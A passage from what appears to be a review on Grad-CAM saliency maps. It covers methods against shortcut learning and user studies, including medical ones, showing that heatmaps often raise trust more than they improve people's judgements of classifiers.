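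Gains in robustness depend on whether the training data contains a shortcut. In Viviano and colleagues' X-ray experiments, several of the methods improved results on the reversed data, but some did harm when the training data contained no shortcut. In that case, ActDiff cut the AUC from 0.93 to 0.63 for enlarged hearts and from 0.76 to 0.60 for pneumonia. Linsley and colleagues report that harmonised networks respond to adversarial attacks in a more human-like way, but this resemblance alone doesn't show how often an attack would succeed.

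Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi (2025), in *Learning to Look*, compared two shortcuts in classifying handwritten digits, one outside the digit and one on it. In the first task, a grey patch at the edge of the picture reveals the correct label during training. In the second, each digit has its own colour in the training pictures, and the test pictures reverse the colours. Their method trains the network to bring its CAM maps closer to those a vision-language model produces for the word "digit". For the coloured digits, they reduced these target maps to a thin band along the digit's outline, to favour shape over colour. The table gives the accuracy on the test pictures.

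| Training | Patch at the edge | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.8% | 0.1% |
| RRR: penalises gradients outside the digit | 99.0% | 0.1% |
| CDEP: penalises explanations that use irrelevant features | 97.2% | 31.0% |
| Concept distillation: trains with examples of concepts | 98.9% | 50.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | 96.2% | 64.9% |

RRR almost completely eliminates the network's reliance on the patch, because the patch lies outside the digit, but it doesn't reduce reliance on colour. A network that uses only colour can have a heatmap that covers the digit perfectly and still misclassify 999 out of 1,000 digits once the colours change. Even the most successful method mislabels about a third of the coloured digits, although the same small network can classify 99% of digits correctly when the only distraction is a patch at the edge.

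## How people judge classifiers from heatmaps

The harm a misleading heatmap does depends on what people conclude from it. Some researchers ask people which heatmap they trust, and others set a task with a right answer, such as predicting the classifier's label or spotting its mistakes. Heatmaps tend to score better on the trust questions than on the tasks.

### Naming the class and rating the network

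Selvaraju and colleagues reported two user studies with Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in the original Grad-CAM paper of 2016. For the first, the researchers took photographs with exactly two labelled kinds of object and drew a map for each kind. Forty-three workers then said which of the two each map depicted. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with Guided Backpropagation. Guessing would give 50%, so Guided Grad-CAM helped modestly and Guided Backpropagation did not help.

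In the second study, 54 workers compared VGG-16 with AlexNet, a weaker network. They saw a photograph that both networks had labelled correctly, along with its label and one map from each network. They rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to +2. The average rating in favour of VGG-16 was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation, where 1 means "slightly more reliable".

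Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that their maps can help people trust the network that generalises better. But Guided Backpropagation alone produced most of the effect, and it later failed the randomisation tests. The study also used only one pair of networks, so the workers could have picked the better network by favouring whichever one produced tidier pictures. Every label was correct, so the study did not test whether the maps help people spot mistakes.

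Both studies tested Guided Grad-CAM, which combines the plain heatmap with Guided Backpropagation, so the workers saw fine outlines and textures instead of soft patches of colour. The first study does measure what the heatmap adds to those outlines, because it compared Guided Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation alone. Neither study tested the heatmap by itself, so the rating of 1.27 is weak evidence of how people would judge a network from the red and blue overlay that most software draws.

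In *Grad-CAM++*, Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) asked 13 people whether Grad-CAM's map or Grad-CAM++'s made them trust the network more, and report that Grad-CAM++'s did. Both maps explained the same network, so there was no right answer, and the study measured preference. The researchers had expected Grad-CAM to do worse because its maps often cover only part of an object, which they thought could undermine trust. But if a network uses only part of the object, a faithful map should cover only that part. Grad-CAM also did better than Grad-CAM++ in the later deletion and insertion tests.

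Researchers still ask about preference. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students to rate how much each map made them trust the classification. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 participants first had to name an object from a heatmap and a masked picture, a task with a right answer. They then saw the whole picture with its label and chose the clearest and most accurate of four heatmaps, including one from Grad-CAM. Someone who knows the label but can't test the network can only check how well each map covers the object, so this second task measures human alignment.

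### Maps that cover too much or too little

Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, studied how people judge that coverage. They computed Grad-CAM maps for a ResNet-50 and drew each one as a mask, contour lines or a heatmap. The mask showed only which pixels exceeded a threshold, the contours joined points of equal value, and the heatmap's colors ran from dark through red to yellow. Ninety people took part, 30 for each type of drawing. In each of 60 trials, they saw an outlined object and nine versions of one map, drawn with different settings, and selected every version they thought captured the object faithfully.

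When a map fitted the object badly, how it was drawn made little difference. As the overlap (IoU) increased, approval rose almost twice as fast for heatmaps and contours as for masks. With one map of a polar bear, a participant accepted six of the nine heatmaps, apparently disregarding the dimmer areas around the bear, while another accepted only three of the nine masks. A mask gives every highlighted pixel the same weight, so the viewer can't discount the weaker ones. Contours and heatmaps did about equally well, but people found contours more tiring to read.

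People were also more tolerant of maps that covered too much than of maps that covered too little. On average, they accepted 3.59 of the nine versions when the map spilled beyond the object and 2.41 when it covered too little, although the instructions asked for maps that covered the object and stayed within it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people forgive an imperfect fit as long as the object is covered. The shading probably contributes, since viewers can ignore faint shading outside the object but can't fill in a part that the map leaves dark. This fits with people accepting 3.90 heatmaps but only 2.63 masks when the map spilled over. They were less tolerant when the extra area was scattered over the picture.

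This tolerance could lead people to miss a shortcut when they are looking for one. If a classifier uses both a dog and the grass around it, the map will cover the dog and extend onto the grass, which is the kind of misfit people most readily accept. Zhao and colleagues didn't test that case. Their participants judged only how well a map fitted an object, not whether the classifier was right.

### Predicting what the classifier will say

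A person who understands a classifier should be able to predict its labels, including the wrong ones. Yang and colleagues asked participants to do this in their 2021 study of Bayesian Teaching, a method that chooses explanations by how well they would teach a simulated learner. The 631 participants saw a photograph and two possible labels, such as "barn" and "flagpole", and predicted which one a ResNet-50 had chosen. The network's label was wrong in two thirds of the trials.

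Without explanations, people mostly assumed that the network would label an image as they would. They correctly predicted its label in 85.3% of the trials where it was right but in only 32.5% of those where it was wrong. With saliency maps and helpful example pictures, they did better when the network was wrong (44.0%) and slightly worse when it was right (78.9%).

When the network was wrong, the maps by themselves raised the odds of a correct prediction by about 54%, whether shown in jet colours or as blurring. When it was right, jet lowered the odds by 46% and blur by 39%. Yang and colleagues think the maps help by showing that the network is using parts of the picture that make no sense to a person. For example, in a photograph of a barn that the network labelled "flagpole", the map highlighted the weathervane more than the building.

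Whether this is an improvement depends on how often the classifier is wrong. Explanations raised the share of correct predictions from 49.8% to 55.0%, but only because the classifier made so many mistakes in the experiment. For a classifier that is right 80% of the time, the same rates would mean that explanations lowered the share from 74.7% to 71.9%. Explanations would help overall only if the classifier was right less than about 64% of the time. The maps were made with a different method, so the figures may not be the same for Grad-CAM.

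### Believing wrong predictions

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested Grad-CAM and three other kinds of explanation in 19 studies with 50 people each. In the agreement task, people saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw four possible classes for one picture, each with its own explanation, and picked the correct one. For Grad-CAM, they also picked the class they thought the network had predicted.

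To stop people from relying on their own knowledge, Kim and colleagues replaced the class names with neutral ones and used bird species that few people can tell apart. They also ran the tasks with everyday photographs from ImageNet. The table gives the results for Grad-CAM.

| Measure | Birds, network right | Birds, network wrong | ImageNet, network right | ImageNet, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
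| Predictions that people believed | 72.4% | 67.2% | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| Picked the correct class out of four | 71.2% | 26.4% | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| Picked the network's class out of four | 69.2% | 53.6% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

People believed most of the wrong predictions. For birds, they were almost as likely to believe a wrong prediction as a correct one. If a bird classifier were right 80% of the time, the predictions people believed would be right 81% of the time.

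The lower rows show that when the network was wrong about a bird, people found the correct class about as often as they would have by guessing (25%), but they identified the network's choice more than half the time. The map for the network's choice apparently looks more convincing than the others, even when that choice is wrong.

Kim and colleagues attribute the results of the agreement task to confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for existing beliefs. That is plausible, but the task had no comparison group without maps, so it doesn't show how much of the participants' belief came from the maps. In a study by Yang and colleagues, participants expected the network to be right before they saw any explanation, and maps made them more sceptical.

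Familiarity with the categories could explain why the two results differ. People who know what barns and flagpoles look like can see that a heatmap highlighting the weathervane is a bad sign for the label "barn". They have nothing to check the map against when the image shows an unfamiliar bird and the label is unnamed, because a red patch on the bird looks reasonable whatever the species. Yang and colleagues likewise found that maps exposed mistakes best in familiar categories.

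Kim and colleagues also found almost no correlation between people's confidence in a prediction and standard measures of how accurately the heatmap located the object. People can believe a prediction even when its heatmap fits the object poorly, so a better fit may not improve their judgements.

People nevertheless valued the explanations. Across all the studies, they wanted a classifier without explanations to be 6.2% more accurate before they would choose it for a low-risk use, such as identifying birds, and 10.9% more accurate for a high-risk one, such as driving. They rated their understanding lower after learning how they had done on the task.

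### When maps help, do nothing or do harm

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, more than half of which used Grad-CAM. The review included only studies that measured performance, not those that asked about trust or preference. Of the 47 studies that compared showing people a map with showing them no explanation, 26 found a benefit, 33 found no effect and 14 found harm. These add up to more than 47 because some studies found different effects under different conditions.

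The task made the biggest difference, as the table shows.

| Task | Usual effect of maps |
|---|---|
| Noticing that a classifier relies on a bias in its data | Helpful |
| Learning to tell similar species apart, with maps as feedback | Helpful |
| Learning how a classifier correctly separates two similar kinds of leaf | Helpful |
| Naming everyday objects | No effect |
| Diagnosing medical images as an expert | Mostly no effect |
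| Working out why a classifier confuses two similar species of fox | No effect |

Müller concludes that heatmaps help when the task depends on knowing where something is. For example, a heatmap can show that a classifier used the background, or show a beginner which part of a leaf to inspect. It doesn't help people tell two similar foxes apart, because the heatmaps for both look alike.

The effect also depends on whether the classifier is right. Maps were more useful to people studying the classifier when it was wrong, as in Yang and colleagues' experiment, but they helped people classify the picture themselves only when the classifier was right. A heatmap may therefore not protect a doctor from a bad prediction.

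Heatmaps did harm in several ways. In a 2019 study, they led medical experts to diagnose disease in normal images. In another study, they made people more likely to agree with the classifier's low-confidence predictions and less likely to agree with its high-confidence ones. Some people also worked more slowly with maps. Professional AI developers generally found maps useful for spotting faults, but sometimes stopped looking once a few maps had revealed one apparent problem.

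Better-looking maps didn't reliably prevent this. Distorting the maps had surprisingly little effect on performance, and in one study well-placed maps made people agree with the classifier whether it was right or not. In one study of radiologists looking for fractures, those with less experience did better with ordinary heatmaps than with a red and blue scheme that showed whether a fracture was present or absent. Readers may therefore need some training to use a signed colour scale, even though it carries more information.

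The review's counts show how often an effect occurred but not how large it was. Müller also included studies with weak methods, and only about half of the 68 studies reported statistical tests.

A heatmap that doesn't describe the classifier can be worse than no heatmap. In experiments with 1,150 people, Fel had participants study 15 example pictures with the classifier's labels and then predict its labels for new ones. While studying, some saw saliency maps, some saw maps of eye-catching regions computed without the classifier, and some saw no maps. People who saw the maps computed without the classifier predicted its labels less well than people who saw none. An unfaithful Grad-CAM map could mislead people in the same way.

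### Checking the evidence

*Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) tested how well people could judge answers that a system had found in scanned documents. Using the regions the system highlighted, people reliably told right answers from wrong ones, and they could often work out the correct answer from the explanations alone. They also said they would double-check answers even when the evidence looked strong.

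This is the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found with birds, probably because the tasks differ. If a system answers a question about an invoice and highlights a line of text, anyone can read the line and see whether it contains the answer, but a layperson can't identify a bird's species from a highlighted wing. Fok and Weld argued in an earlier review, which Müller cites, that explanations help only as far as they let people verify the answer. The document study fits that view.

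When a heatmap leaves the evidence unclear, people guess what it is. In *Seeing through the Eyes of AI* (2026), participants pointed a camera at real objects and watched the heatmap change as they moved. One saw warm colours over the writing on a can of beans and guessed, from the location alone, that the text held some information. Because the display was live, though, participants could move closer and explore further, which isn't possible with a single printed map.

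The same display raised some people's trust and lowered others'. One participant trusted the system more after learning "why and when it fails", and another trusted it less after seeing background objects confuse it. Both reactions are sensible, so a rise in average trust wouldn't show that a display works.

*LLEXICORP* (2025) describes a system that names the visual concepts a network responds to and highlights where they occur. People agreed that the highlighted areas showed the stated concept in only 61% of responses. When they agreed with both the visual pattern and the areas, they called the explanation useful in 89% of responses. So naming a feature helps only if people can find it in the highlighted region. Müller's review found that combining locations with concepts did better than maps alone in every study that tried it, as with the TCAV scores that led people to reject a faulty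 dog classifier.

*Explaining Facial Expression Recognition* (2025) counted trust as appropriate when people expected a facial expression classifier to agree with them on faces it labelled correctly and to disagree on faces it labelled wrongly. Pictures that explained the label through facial action units (movements of particular facial muscles) produced more appropriate trust than saliency maps or no explanation. Questionnaires about trust and satisfaction showed no significant differences, so questionnaires alone would have missed the effect.

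### Doctors and radiographers

Misreading a heatmap could matter most in medicine. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showed Grad-CAM heatmaps to 40 qualified radiographers and 54 students looking for injuries and disease in X-rays of arms and hands. The classifier had done well in the laboratory but correctly diagnosed only 12 of the 21 cases in the study. Each participant received three cases, gave a first opinion, and could revise it after seeing the heatmaps and again after seeing the classifier's diagnosis and confidence.

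The feedback improved accuracy, but not when the classifier was wrong or, for students, when the X-ray showed a problem. So the heatmaps didn't help people avoid the classifier's mistakes, which agrees with Müller's finding about people who classify pictures themselves. All groups reported less trust at the end than at the beginning, which seems reasonable because the classifier got 43% of the cases wrong.

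The feedback always came after a first look, so part of the improvement may come from looking twice. Rainey and colleagues collected their data in 2021, but their study is more informative than most because they deliberately used a poor classifier. People have few chances to be misled by a classifier that is nearly always right.

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a much more favourable result. Three radiologists read 912 images without Grad-CAM and then read the same images with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, meaning errors fell from about 30 to about one, and they read about 25% faster. But they had already seen every image before they read it with a heatmap, and this alone could have made them faster and more accurate.

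The heatmap also shows where the classifier detects a possible tumour. A radiologist could use this as a second opinion without understanding the classifier any better. Müller left such detection studies out of the review because they don't separate the benefit of the heatmap from that of the classifier's answer. A fairer comparison would vary the order of the readings and include a group that sees the classifier's answer without a heatmap.

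Studies in this field often use very small groups of experts. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, three blood specialists each rated a different set of 50 Grad-CAM maps for relevance, usefulness and effect on their trust, so the ratings can't show whether they would have agreed about the same map.

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. They treat any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, which would include both the lung and the blood-cell studies. They call the overall evidence "methodologically fragile".

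Their main finding, which matches the pattern outside medicine, is that heatmaps and similar explanations often improved clinicians' opinions of a system but had less clear effects on their decisions and on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. In several studies, explanations based on examples or concepts improved both opinions and measured performance. A hospital that adopts heatmaps because its doctors like them therefore has little evidence that diagnoses will improve.

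Even people who judge heatmaps perfectly might not be able to tell from them whether a classifier is right. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested two network designs and three explanation methods at three sites, and concluded that overlap between a map and the area marked as abnormal is not evidence of a correct diagnosis. One result reversed from site to site, which a study at a single hospital could not have revealed. No radiologists took part as readers, so it remains unknown how they would use such maps at a hospital where the classifier is new.
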